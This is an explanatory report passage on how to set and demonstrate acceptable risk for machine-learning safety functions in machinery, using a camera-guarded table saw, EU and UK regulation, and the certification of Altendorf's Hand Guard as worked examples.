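But a stricter limit for learned components can cause injuries. Suppose a better network lowers the risk on the automatic saw to 1 in 200,000, half that of the hood, and everyone trusts the estimate. A limit of 1 in a million would still rule out the network, and operators would keep using the more dangerous hood. The stricter limit makes sense only if the estimate may be wrong. In that case, the manufacturer should provide better evidence, but the limit should stay the same as for other components.

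Uncertainty also differs from novelty. The Netherlands tolerates an annual risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from existing facilities but only 1 in a million from new ones, according to Water Power Magazine. Building safety into a new plant usually costs less than adding it to an old one, which is a reason to set a stricter limit for new plants. That reason applies equally to a new conventional saw and a new saw with a learned component, so the Dutch limits are not a precedent for treating a new technology more strictly.

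The argument from copying is stronger, though it does not lead to a stricter level for each joiner. If 5,000 camera saws each have a 1 in 5,000 risk of causing an injury in a year, they cause one injury a year on average. The injuries might be scattered over the years, or a new kind of glove might cause ten every tenth year. The average is the same, and so is each joiner's long-run risk if the glove is equally likely to reach any workshop. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, under which an accident that kills 50 or more at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. This limit does not cover ten joiners who each lose a finger in a different workshop.

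Still, ten injuries within a few weeks are worse than the average alone would show, because an early warning could have prevented most of them. A manufacturer can therefore sell only a few saws at first, require customers to report every injury, and build in a way to stop all saws remotely. Copying also helps, because one corrected version of the network can repair all 5,000 saws. Conventional programs are copied too, so the same precautions make sense for them.

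### A more lenient level

A more lenient level is easiest to defend where the alternative is no protection. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning against operator errors that pose a very low risk. People had accepted that risk without a warning, so even a warning that often fails to appear may be better than none. The target for such a warning could be much less demanding than those in IEC 61508. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* likewise describes safety as something to balance against the benefits people would otherwise forgo.

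The table saw fits this argument, except that the risk of losing a finger is not very low. The camera prevents nine out of ten injuries, and nobody has a better way to prevent these cuts. But the benefit depends on how joiners behave. If they trust the camera and put their hands in danger ten times as often, the number of injuries returns to its old level, and at twenty times as often it is double that level.

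It also matters whether a guard is really impossible. A manufacturer has an incentive to claim that it is, because a camera may be cheaper or sell better than a clamp that holds the workpiece. Adler and Klaes would therefore first require evidence that conventional software can hardly replace the learned component, and then further measures to limit the consequences of its errors. DGUV Test also prefers conventional technology where it is sufficient.

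There is no comparable reason for leniency on the automatic saw, because the alternative is a hood that works. Dong and colleagues suggest judging learned systems by equivalence either to systems without AI or to human performance. On the saw, these standards give opposite results. The camera falls short of the hood, but it has a positive risk balance compared with an unguarded blade watched only by the operator. An assessor has to compare the camera with the protection people would actually have without the network, which is the hood, since nobody proposes to run the saw unguarded.

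A manufacturer can sometimes avoid the question by selling the camera as an assistance system, which does not count as risk reduction. The table saw must then be acceptable without the camera, and a joinery that already uses such saws can only benefit from the camera, provided the joiners do not become careless. If the saw is unacceptable without the camera, the joiner's safety depends on the network even if the manufacturer calls the camera an assistance system.

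The most defensible rule is probably to compare the network with the best practicable protection for the task. The acceptable risk is then the same as for conventional technology wherever a conventional guard exists, and higher where none does. The higher limit should apply only until somebody develops a suitable guard.

### The level and the confidence that it is met

A limit on risk and the confidence that a machine meets it are separate requirements. Kläs and colleagues illustrate this with a network that detects stop signs. It may miss at most 0.2 per cent of them without a warning, and the developers must show this with 99.99 per cent confidence. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, a network exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, but a network must miss fewer than 149 to pass. If the required confidence were 95 per cent, about 176 misses would be acceptable under the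 same limit.

For the saw at PL d, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.99 per cent increases the number of approaches required without a miss from 30 million to 92 million. Keeping the confidence at 95 per cent and making the limit ten times stricter increases the number to 300 million. An assessor worried about weak evidence should therefore ask for more confidence before asking for a lower risk.

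A lenient limit, on the other hand, can be easy to demonstrate. To show that the camera on the table saw catches at least nine in ten dangerous approaches, the developers need 29 such approaches without a miss for 95 per cent confidence, or 88 for 99.99 per cent. They can stage 88 approaches with dummy hands in a few days. It therefore makes sense to demand high confidence in a modest claim about the risk, especially when the joiner has to rely on the result.

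These percentages cover only the chance of a lucky sample, not the possibility that the staged accidents differ from real ones. Kläs and colleagues include part of this doubt in the calculation. If q is the share of uses outside the conditions for which the developers designed the network, and p the miss rate within them, the overall miss rate is at most

p(1 − q) + q

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the network misses everything outside those conditions. In the stop-sign example, a trip across the border into France or a new design of sign would fall outside them. With q = 0.0005, the test has to show a miss rate of about 0.15 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent.

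On the table saw, with its lenient limit of one miss in ten, unfamiliar gloves could appear in 2 per cent of the dangerous approaches, and the test would then have to show a miss rate of at most 8.2 per cent instead of 10. That correction is small, but it would be decisive for a saw at PL d, where even one padded glove in a million approaches would be ten times the allowance. The estimate of this share, q, comes mostly from past data and expert judgement, so the manufacturer should choose a pessimistic value.

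### Combining a fixed target with ALARP

Kläs and colleagues propose a two-part safety case that combines these criteria. One argument has to show, with a stated confidence, that the component meets a numerical target, which can come from MEM or a positive risk balance. The other has to show that the risk is ALARP.

Each argument makes up for a weakness of the other. A developer can do everything practicable and still end up with a network that is too dangerous, because the technology is not good enough yet. The target rules out such a network. A developer may meet a lenient target after only a week, and ALARP then requires further work.

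The arguments also need different evidence. Better training data and careful error analysis help reduce the risk, but they don't show how large it is. To show that, developers need to test the system on separate data and, once the machine is in use, check that conditions still match those of the tests.

For the camera on the automatic saw, the target would be the hood's 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 20,000, the camera misses that target, however much effort its developers make. For the table saw, the target could be 1 in 5,000, with 99.99 per cent confidence that the camera catches nine out of ten dangerous approaches. Even if the camera meets this target, ALARP requires the manufacturer to fit the £300 circuit, provided the circuit works for these cuts.

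ALARP is hard to apply to networks, though. A developer can't decide whether another 10,000 images of gloves are worth their price without knowing how many injuries they would prevent, which is usually unknown until someone has collected the images and retrained the network. A workable substitute is to continue until further rounds of training bring hardly any improvement, although progress may stall only because the developers keep collecting images of the same kinds of gloves. The two arguments also leave open which target to choose. If the manufacturer alone chooses it, the joiners who use the table saw have no say in whether 1 in 5,000 is good enough.

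## What does the law require of a machine that learns, before and after it is sold?

When someone accepts a table saw with a risk of 1 in 5,000, that figure applies to the network inside it at the time. If the network keeps learning in the workshop, the risk can change while the paperwork stays the same. European law therefore makes manufacturers assess foreseeable changes before the sale and requires an independent examination of some learning systems. Experts disagree about whether a network that no longer learns needs that examination. In July 2026, the European Union moved its rules on artificial intelligence in machines to a different law, and the Commission has yet to write most of the rules under that law.

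### Why continuing learning undermines the evidence

Suppose testers recorded 30 million approaches without a miss, which is enough for PL d. The manufacturer then sells 5,000 saws to joineries, and every night each saw adjusts its parameters using the day's images. After the first night, the saws run 5,000 different networks, and the test result applies to none of them.

According to DGUV Test, continuing learning is meant to correct errors caused by limited training data or to adapt to gradually changing conditions, so the new versions may be better. But nobody in a joinery labels the new images. If the saw's own decisions are used as labels, a padded glove that it missed enters the training data as "no hand", which reinforces the error. The operator could supply labels by pressing a button after each needless stop, but an impatient operator may also press it after justified stops. Even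 with correct labels, if a month of new images shows only bare hands, the network can become worse at recognising gloves because the new images include no examples of them.

DGUV Test requires that continuing learning have no dangerous effect on safety functions. It says this is very difficult to ensure because someone would have to keep verifying the system while it is in use.

### Five remedies and their limits

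A manufacturer can limit what the learning may change. Limiting the size of the parameter changes is not enough, because even a small change may lower the score for an image of a hand from 0.31 to 0.29, and if the threshold for stopping is 0.3, the blade then keeps turning. The manufacturer can better limit the risk by keeping the examined network running beside the learning one and stopping the blade when either detects a hand. The miss rate then cannot rise above that of the examined network. However, learning can then only add stops, not remove needless ones, and removing them may be the main reason a joinery wants a saw that learns.

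Developers can retest a new version if they have saved the images from the original test. At 30 images per approach, 30 million approaches make 900 million images. A computer that processes 1,000 a second can get through them in about ten days, which is practical for one version a year. If 5,000 saws each change overnight, checking them all would take the same computer about 140 years. The saved images also lack whatever is new in the joinery, such as the gloves that prompted the change. And if the developers keep correcting a version until it passes, they have in effect trained it on the test, so passing is only weak evidence that it is safe.

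Updating a frozen network avoids thousands of different versions. If the saws send difficult images to the manufacturer, its engineers can use them for the next version. But the joinery with the padded gloves has to wait months for it, and an update that helps a hundred such joineries may introduce a new error at the other 4,900.

Field monitoring is meant to reveal such errors. DGUV Test expects manufacturers to collect information about their product in use and about similar products on the market, and to check whether new risks have appeared or known ones are no longer acceptable. Injuries on the saw are too rare to reveal a change in risk quickly. If 5,000 saws together cause one injury a year on average and an update doubles the risk, the manufacturer should expect two injuries in the following year. But even at the old risk, two or more injuries would occur in about one year in four.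 A sudden, large drop in how often a saw stops would be a faster signal. The network may be failing to detect hands, or the joiner may have become more careful, so someone has to visit the joinery to find out.

If an update makes the machine dangerous, the manufacturer can fix the problem by restoring the earlier version. If new lamps or gloves caused the problem, the earlier version may be just as bad or worse, and the joinery should stop relying on the camera until the manufacturer has tested a correction.

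### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, show that it meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, and affix the CE mark. If the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has listed for this purpose, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may instead choose another solution and justify it in the technical file.

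According to the recitals, which explain a European law but are not binding by themselves, the risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale, and risks that may arise over the machine's life because its behaviour is intended to evolve. The maker of a learning saw would therefore have to consider, before selling it, how a month of bare hands or an impatient operator could change the network.

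A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG. Annex III requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. For a robot arm, the limit can be a box that the arm may not leave, which a conventional controller can enforce. For hand detection, the natural limit is a miss rate, which nobody can measure directly while a saw is running. The manufacturer could comply by freezing the network or running the examined network beside the learning one.

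Annex III also contains duties that matter after the sale. The machine must log each version of safety software installed on it and keep that record for five years after the installation. If its control system has self-evolving behaviour and works with some autonomy, it must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. If a joiner lost a finger, an investigator could use these records to find out which network was running and perhaps what score it gave the last image.

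In the European Union, anyone who makes a "substantial" modification to a machine after it is sold must assess its conformity again. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes either of two kinds of protection necessary. The first is guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, and the second is measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

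This definition of a substantial modification suits a new robot arm on an old machine better than a new network in an old saw. Suppose a joinery installs a network from another supplier, and it misses twice as many hands as the old one. The manufacturer did not plan the change, and it has increased the risk. But the joinery could fix the problem by reinstalling the old network, without adding a guard, so it could argue that the modification was not substantial. Learning that the manufacturer planned falls outside the definition, even if it makes the saw more dangerous. For such a saw, legal protection depends almost entirely on the assessment before the sale.

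### When a third party has to examine the machine

Manufacturers of most machines carry out the conformity assessment themselves. For the categories in Annex I, they may need a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has authorised. A summary by the European Parliament lists the six categories in Part A, for which a notified body is always compulsory. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The two new ones are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

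Part B contains further categories, including hand-fed circular saws and, as Wolny and colleagues note, protective devices that detect people. According to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group, manufacturers of Part B products may declare conformity without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements. When the group met in April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision to list such standards under the new Regulation.

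When a learning system is built into a machine, the notified bodies have agreed to examine only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The saw's maker therefore doesn't need to have the table and motor examined as well. But the camera's miss rate also depends on the joinery, so a notified body can hardly judge the camera without considering how joiners use the saw.

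A type-examination certificate, which a notified body issues after examining a specimen of the product, lasts at most five years. The manufacturer must also report changes that may affect conformity and get them approved. This procedure suits an annual update but cannot work for a network that changes every night. The notified body would instead have to examine the learning procedure and its limits, and there is no agreed method for doing that yet.

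### What does "self-evolving behaviour" mean?

None of the 38 definitions in Article 3 of the Regulation covers self-evolving behaviour. Wolny and colleagues understand the term to cover only systems that continue to learn after the sale or during use. On that reading, a network that has finished its training, like the one in the saw, would not belong in Part A. Gowling WLG, by contrast, tells its clients that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body.

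The recitals give each side some support. Under recital 55, the rules on third-party assessment should not apply to software that is incapable of learning or evolving. A frozen network can do neither, which supports Wolny and colleagues. But the recital describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the network's decisions in the ordinary sense. Recital 54 justifies third-party assessment by the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. Opacity and dependence on data apply to a frozen network as much as to a learning one. One condition for placing a category in Part A is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology, and that uncertainty remains after training ends.

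The interpretation by Wolny and colleagues fits the wording better, because a frozen network does not evolve by itself. Gowling WLG's interpretation fits the reasons behind the rule better, but the firm gives no argument for it and may simply have been shortening the law for busy clients. The narrower interpretation still leaves a difficult case. If the manufacturer retrains the network automatically and installs a new version on every saw each night, no version learns in use, but the joiner faces the same changing behaviour as if the saw kept learning.

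Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a regularly updated page from a supplier of compliance software, reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed the first four chapters of the Commission's explanatory guide on 5 November 2026. They cover protection against corruption and the safety of control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. A separate group is drafting the text on safety functions that use artificial intelligence, but the editors had not fully approved it in October. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding. The notified bodies' recommendations on the two new categories do not define the term either.

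For the frozen hand detector, the dispute matters less at present than one might expect:

| Hand detector | If only continuing learning counts | If all machine learning counts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning in the joinery | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen, and no harmonised standard covers it | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen, and the maker fully applies a harmonised standard that covers it | Maker's own declaration | Notified body |

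The middle row describes the situation in 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation for occupational safety, confirms that no harmonised standard under the Regulation yet deals with artificial intelligence. The saw's manufacturer therefore needs a notified body under either interpretation. The difference between the interpretations will matter once a suitable standard exists.

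The difference in interpretation may already matter for machines that are in neither part of Annex I. If the maker of a driverless warehouse truck builds in a frozen network that detects people, Gowling WLG's interpretation requires a notified body to examine the network. Under the narrower interpretation, the maker could probably declare conformity alone, even though the truck can kill someone and the saw can only cut off a finger. Until the guide appears, the maker would be wise to ask a notified body anyway. The Regulation also empowers the Commission to end the uncertainty by adding frozen networks to Annex I.

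### Article 9 of the AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 law covering many sectors, sets more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), a system in a product is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component and the product must undergo third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation thus determines which machines the AI Act treats as high-risk.

Wolny and colleagues conclude that a person detector whose learning is frozen would cease to be high-risk once its manufacturer could follow a harmonised standard instead of using a notified body. The British government disagrees in a memorandum attached to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. It counts products as high-risk even if following the standards lets the manufacturer opt out of using a notified body. The British view seems stronger, because the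 AI Act itself sets conditions for manufacturers of high-risk systems who want to use such an opt-out. It is also more sensible, because publishing a standard for a hand detector does not make the detector less critical.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the developer, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of data collected after the sale. It must then take measures against these risks in much the same order as the three steps for machinery. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance.

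The residual risk must then be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The second condition prevents a provider from dividing a large risk into many small ones and accepting each separately. Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider judges first, and a notified body or an authority may disagree. For the saw, the provider would still have to choose a criterion, such as ALARP or a comparison with existing machines.

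Article 9 also differs from ALARP in requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", with no mention of cost. Taken literally, this would never allow the saw's developers to stop collecting images of gloves, because they could always collect another thousand. Under the more lenient recitals of the Machinery Regulation, people should consider the state of the art and technical and economic needs when applying its requirements. Anyone who transfers Article 9 into machinery law therefore has to decide how much weight to give cost.

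### How machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the Commission that task. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. An annex to the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, while only a few provisions, including the rule that defines what is high-risk, apply to products under those in Section B. The omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so Article 9 will not apply directly to the saw.

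In return, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk systems to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's duties on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its provisions on quality management, log retention, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with that of the AI Act, and the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

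Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this period by another two months. The Commission should therefore finish by about the beginning of April 2028, and preferably much earlier, because manufacturers need time to adapt their designs. In August 2026, EUROGIP still referred to these as future acts, and it expects the effect of the change to depend on their exact content.

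In the interim, the omnibus lets manufacturers use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation. This is of limited help because the standards are late, which the omnibus cites as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and because Annex III does not yet contain the requirements the standards are supposed to support.

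### Is the change an improvement?

Over 50 industry associations had asked for the move in a joint letter led by the technology association DIGITALEUROPE. In its press release *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimates that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer will save up to €600,000 in the first year. About 98 per cent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized.

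The estimate deserves some caution because it relies on a report from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, and "up to" describes the most expensive case. The phrase "double conformity assessment" also exaggerates the problem. Under a recommendation that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed in November 2025, a notified body for machinery could also check the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body under that Act. The AI Act also let manufacturers combine its risk management with their existing procedures. A manufacturer would still have had to follow two laws and two sets of standards, so a single set of requirements probably saves work, but not the cost of a complete second examination.

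Writing in Social Europe, Ståhl and Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation argue against the change. They describe a forklift whose automatic braking system fails to detect one of the driver's colleagues. The driver brakes just in time, but nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. They fear that workers will lack specific protection until 2028, and that the Commission will weaken the AI Act's safeguards when it transfers them. They argue that standards cannot fill the gap, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

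Their point about standards is sound, but another cause of the gap until 2028 is that the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for products to 2 August 2028. The forklift's maker would have had no such duties before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. From January 2027, the maker must meet the general requirements of the Machinery Regulation, including those for control systems. Whether it must also keep records of the brake's decisions depends on whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving, which is a further reason to settle what that term means.

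The change creates a risk of delay. Under the old arrangement, the duties would have begun automatically on the due date. Now they begin only if the Commission finishes the delegated act and neither Parliament nor the Council blocks it. The list of duties to transfer also leaves out the AI Act's requirement that employers inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. National law may require employers to tell workers anyway, but the omnibus does not oblige the Commission to preserve this duty.

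Ståhl and Romani also warn against narrowing the term "safety component". The omnibus has already clarified that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance do not qualify, so the maker of the saw might describe its camera as mere assistance to avoid the high-risk rules. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. That would probably include the camera if joiners rely on it to stop the blade.

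The procedure gives critics another reason for concern. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment on machinery came at short notice and was long contentious. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not amend the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission did no separate impact assessment for the omnibus. A single set of rules for machines is a reasonable aim, but nobody can say whether workers will be as well protected as under the AI Act until the Commission has written the requirements.

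### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom has two regimes. In Northern Ireland, the Machinery Regulation applies under the Windsor Framework, the agreement that governs trade there after Brexit, and the Commission's delegated acts will too. The British government has not decided whether the AI Act should also apply there. Great Britain keeps its own regulations from 2008 but still accepts machines with the CE mark. The government plans to bring these regulations closer to the European ones and is considering requirements for artificial intelligence. It expects little immediate effect because it believes few machines currently meet the high-risk conditions. If it is right, the savings DIGITALEUROPE hopes for and the dangers the trade unions fear will both be small at first.

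In the United States, federal workplace law requires employers to guard machines. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's woodworking rules require a hood over the blade of a hand-fed circular ripsaw, and a camera does not replace it. Federal law does not require an independent body to examine a saw's neural network before the sale. American rules for medical devices address learning more directly. A manufacturer can submit a plan with the device that describes future changes, how it will retrain and test the software, and what could go wrong. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can install changes that follow it without a new application. A similar plan for the saw could allow retraining on new images of gloves but no change to the blade's stopping time. It would speed up updates for foreseen problems, but an update for an unforeseen type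 of glove might still need a new approval.

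## How are learned protective functions used in machinery today?

A real counterpart to the fictional saw has been available to joineries since May 2022. This circular saw lowers its blade below the table when trained software detects a hand too close to the blade. Its maker sells the hand detection as an assistance system, so the detection does not count toward risk reduction. Wolny and colleagues list saws, driverless factory vehicles and autonomous construction vehicles as potential safety-critical uses of artificial intelligence, and report that some of these applications are already in use as assistance functions.

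In Germany, this route follows the position of the statutory accident insurers. They compensate people injured at work, and their testing bodies also examine machines.

### The testing bodies' principles

DGUV Test, the insurers' network of testing bodies, published ten principles for artificial intelligence in April 2021. One is to prefer conventional technology wherever it can do the task. DGUV Test's reason is that engineers usually build safety functions with two channels and diagnostics, whereas assessors can examine a deep neural network only with black-box methods. It intends to adapt or abandon this preference as technology advances.

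Other principles limit what a learned component may be used for. An assistance system may support people but does not count as a safety function, and the operator must always be able to take full control. DGUV Test restricts continuing learning and also requires a separate "decision-maker" to keep a machine controlled by artificial intelligence in an acceptable state, for example by switching it to a restricted mode or shutting it down. The decision-maker must comply with a functional safety standard. It may itself use artificial intelligence if the data, hardware and software meet certain conditions, but this permission has little practical effect because DGUV Test also says that systems based on artificial intelligence cannot currently replace classical protective devices.

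Manufacturers must also not suggest that a system is safer than it is. They have to describe its limits, display whether it is working and, where possible, warn operators who approach those limits. A hand detector can meet only part of this requirement, because it can report a dirty lens but cannot warn the joiner about a glove it fails to recognise.

DGUV Test's catalogue lists the April 2021 edition of the principles, and a test document from February 2026 still recommends them as a possible basis for assessing artificial intelligence. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2021, but the principles are mainly about proof, which has improved much less.

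Beckers wrote in 2025 that rigorous proof remains difficult because tests are incomplete, networks are opaque, and the methods in ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 carry over to artificial intelligence only to a limited extent. New standards may solve the last problem by specifying which evidence manufacturers should provide, but they will not reduce the number of possible situations. Beckers expects proof to become more likely as research and standards advance, and recommends assistance functions until then.

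### Five classes of assistance

The detailed rules are in DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems* (2026), known as GS-BAU-70. The current edition took effect on 1 February 2026. It covers assistance systems with or without artificial intelligence and divides them into five classes.

| Class | What the system does | Example | Part of the risk reduction? |
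|---|---|---|---|
| A | Informs the user | Night vision display | No |
| B | Warns the user | Alarm for a person near the machine | No |
| C | Intervenes, but the user can override it | Hand detection on a saw | No |
| D | Intervenes, but the user can override it | Adaptive cruise control | Yes |
| E | Works fully automatically, with no override | Driverless loading | Outside the document's scope |

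The same device can belong to class D if the manufacturer counts it towards the required risk reduction, or to class C if not. In class D, it must meet all functional safety requirements, such as those of ISO 13849-1. In class C, it needs no PL or SIL, but its design must take functional safety into account, and it must detect and report failures that the user would not otherwise notice. Beckers, who cites the 2022 edition, writes that assistance functions make no formal contribution to risk reduction. In the 2026 edition, this is true of classes A to C but not of class D.

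Testers check a system's reliability, for example through endurance tests and detection rates. GS-BAU-70 sets no minimum detection rate, and the testing body decides how often to repeat a test and under which conditions. This flexibility is understandable in a document that covers both cruise control and saws, but it allows two systems with class C certificates to have very different miss rates. The document also requires systems in classes A to C to be as reliable as users can reasonably expect. This is an awkward standard because advertising can raise users' expectations without improving the system.

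### From the camera to the blade

The German manufacturer Altendorf sells the F 45 saw with an assistance system called Hand Guard. DGUV's *Improvement of work safety at circular saw benches and dimension saws* describes an earlier project with the same idea. The project, completed in 2007, aimed to build a prototype that would stop a saw within 40 milliseconds when video images showed part of the operator's body in the danger zone.

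The main independent account of Hand Guard comes from the accident insurers' Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, IFA (2024). Technical details are also in BG BAU's *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen* (2023), an information sheet from the construction industry's accident insurer, and in IMTEST's *World First* (2022), a magazine article. Together they describe this sequence:

1. **Start-up test.** The system has to detect both of the operator's hands, or the blade will not start.
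2. **Sensing.** Two cameras watch an area of 1,558 by 1,262 millimetres.
3. **Decision.** Trained software searches the images for hands. It does not learn while the saw is in use.
4. **Warning.** When a hand gets dangerously close, a light on the hood turns from green to red. The blade then slows down, and the operator feels the resistance.
5. **Blade movement.** If the hand comes closer still, the saw stops the blade and lowers it below the table. BG BAU gives a time of 50 to 210 milliseconds for the lowering.
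6. **Restart.** The saw is ready again within 20 seconds according to BG BAU, or 10 according to the company, and the blade is undamaged.

A hand moving at two metres per second travels 10 centimetres in 50 milliseconds and 42 centimetres in 210 milliseconds. If the saw lowered its blade for every hand within 42 centimetres, it would interrupt many ordinary cuts, so the software presumably reacts to a fast hand at a greater distance than to a slow one.

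The start-up test is a clever way to deal with unfamiliar gloves. If the frozen network cannot recognise a joiner's padded gloves in the morning, it will probably miss them all day, and the test reveals this before the blade turns. A similar test would be much less useful for detecting random failures, because a relay that works at start-up can weld shut an hour later.

However, the joiner may change gloves after the test. The network may also recognise two open hands during the test but later miss fingertips behind a board. The system can detect more than two hands, but a second person at the saw may never have taken the test. IFA therefore advises anyone who joins the operator to check first that the system detects their hands too.

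### What the examiners certified

In 2019, BGHM, the accident insurer for the wood and metal trades, asked IFA to evaluate the manufacturer's concept. Altendorf explains that no standard existed for such a system, so BGHM and IFA drew up the requirements themselves. By May 2022, IFA had examined the specification and tested the finished system with different skin colours, dirty and tattooed hands, various hand positions and changing light.

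The system passed, but IFA classed it as an assistance system, not a protective device. A protective device would have needed proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, which IFA considers impossible with machine learning. The saw therefore has to keep the blade guard that the standard requires, which also protects the operator from flying chips.

IFA's condition probably means reliable detection when nothing is broken, which a light curtain offers and a network does not. Taken literally, the condition would be stricter than any performance level, because even PL e allows an occasional dangerous failure. A limit on the miss rate would be a more useful requirement for networks than complete certainty, because testers could measure how close a network comes to that limit.

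The examination covered different things for different parts of the saw:

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Hand detection | Passed the function tests, but counts only as assistance |
| Control system | Designed to PL c |
| Reaction | Suitable for hands moving at up to two metres per second |
| Blade guard | Remains compulsory |
| Complete saw | Has an EC type-examination certificate from BGHM |

BG BAU attributes the PL c in the table to the design of the control system and lists the reliability of the hand detection separately. The rating is therefore not evidence that the network misses hands less often than PL c permits. PL c would also be too low if the function alone had to keep a hand from the blade, which requires PL d or PL e on the fictional saw.

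Buyers of other products should also check what the certificate covers. A SIL or PL on a camera with a neural network can apply to the computer and its diagnostics, to a conventional monitor that can stop the machine, or to the network's decisions. Buyers can judge from it how rarely the camera overlooks someone only if it applies to the network's decisions.

A certificate also applies to a particular version. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) states that all saws delivered with the system since August 2025 have a new generation of it, with an "expanded AI database" that reduces unintended stops. The network was presumably retrained. The tests that IFA describes ended in May 2022, so they provide little evidence of how well the new network recognises hands. Better recognition could reduce unintended stops, but so could a higher detection threshold, which would cause the system to miss more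 hands.

### The maker's claims and the evidence

Altendorf's best evidence is a test by the research institute Fraunhofer IPA that compared the camera system with a capacitive one, which senses human tissue electrically. Altendorf's summary, *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* (2023), reports that both systems detected the test pieces and lowered the blade at speeds between 0.2 and 2 metres per second, but only the camera system left the test pieces undamaged in every trial.

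The distances involved make this plausible. BG BAU describes a capacitive system from the manufacturer Felder that uses the blade as a sensor and reacts when a hand is a few millimetres away. At a distance of five millimetres, the saw has 25 milliseconds to react to a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second, but only 2.5 milliseconds at two metres per second. The camera detects the hand much earlier. IMTEST's claim that all known capacitive systems react only after brief contact with the skin is too broad, because BG BAU describes the Felder system as reacting to an approaching hand.

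The comparison does not establish how often the camera misses real hands, because the test pieces were visible to it under the selected conditions and Altendorf's summary does not give the number of trials. The comparison also affects how to apply DGUV Test's preference for conventional technology. A capacitive sensor may be enough to limit injuries at normal working speeds, but the camera performed better in these tests at preventing any contact when a hand slips.

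Some claims conflict with the independent findings. In Furniture Production, a dealer promotes a "continued learning capability" through which the system improves itself, but IFA states that the system does not learn during use. Altendorf's *Accidents at work involving sliding table saws* argues that the German GS safety mark means such systems are recognised as effective technical protective measures. A customer could easily take this to mean that the system is a protective device, a classification that IFA refused. Altendorf also says that the system recognises suitable gloves, but IFA's list of tested influences does not mention gloves.

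BG BAU, which is not the manufacturer, also reads the evidence generously when it says that a trial of 50 machines over 15 months proved the system effective and reliable. If each machine ran 2,000 hours a year, the trial covered 125,000 machine-hours. Even with no misses, the rule of three would support an upper limit of only 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, which is low enough for PL a but not for PL b.

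The trial was also too small to show that the camera prevents injuries. At the illustrative risk used earlier, in which one joiner in 500 loses a finger each year, 50 saws without cameras would cause an average of 0.125 such injuries in 15 months, and there would be an 88 per cent chance of no such injury. A trial of this size can still reveal practical problems, such as frequent needless stops.

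### Detecting people around construction machines

The driver of an excavator or wheel loader cannot see everyone standing near it. Some systems therefore use a camera and trained software to distinguish people from objects, and warn the driver when a person is too close. GS-BAU-70 puts systems that only warn in class B and those that also brake the machine in class C. Netzwerk Baumaschinen's *Personen-/Objekterkennung, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2025), a guide to these technologies, covers vehicles on building sites, in quarrying and in the glass and ceramics industry.

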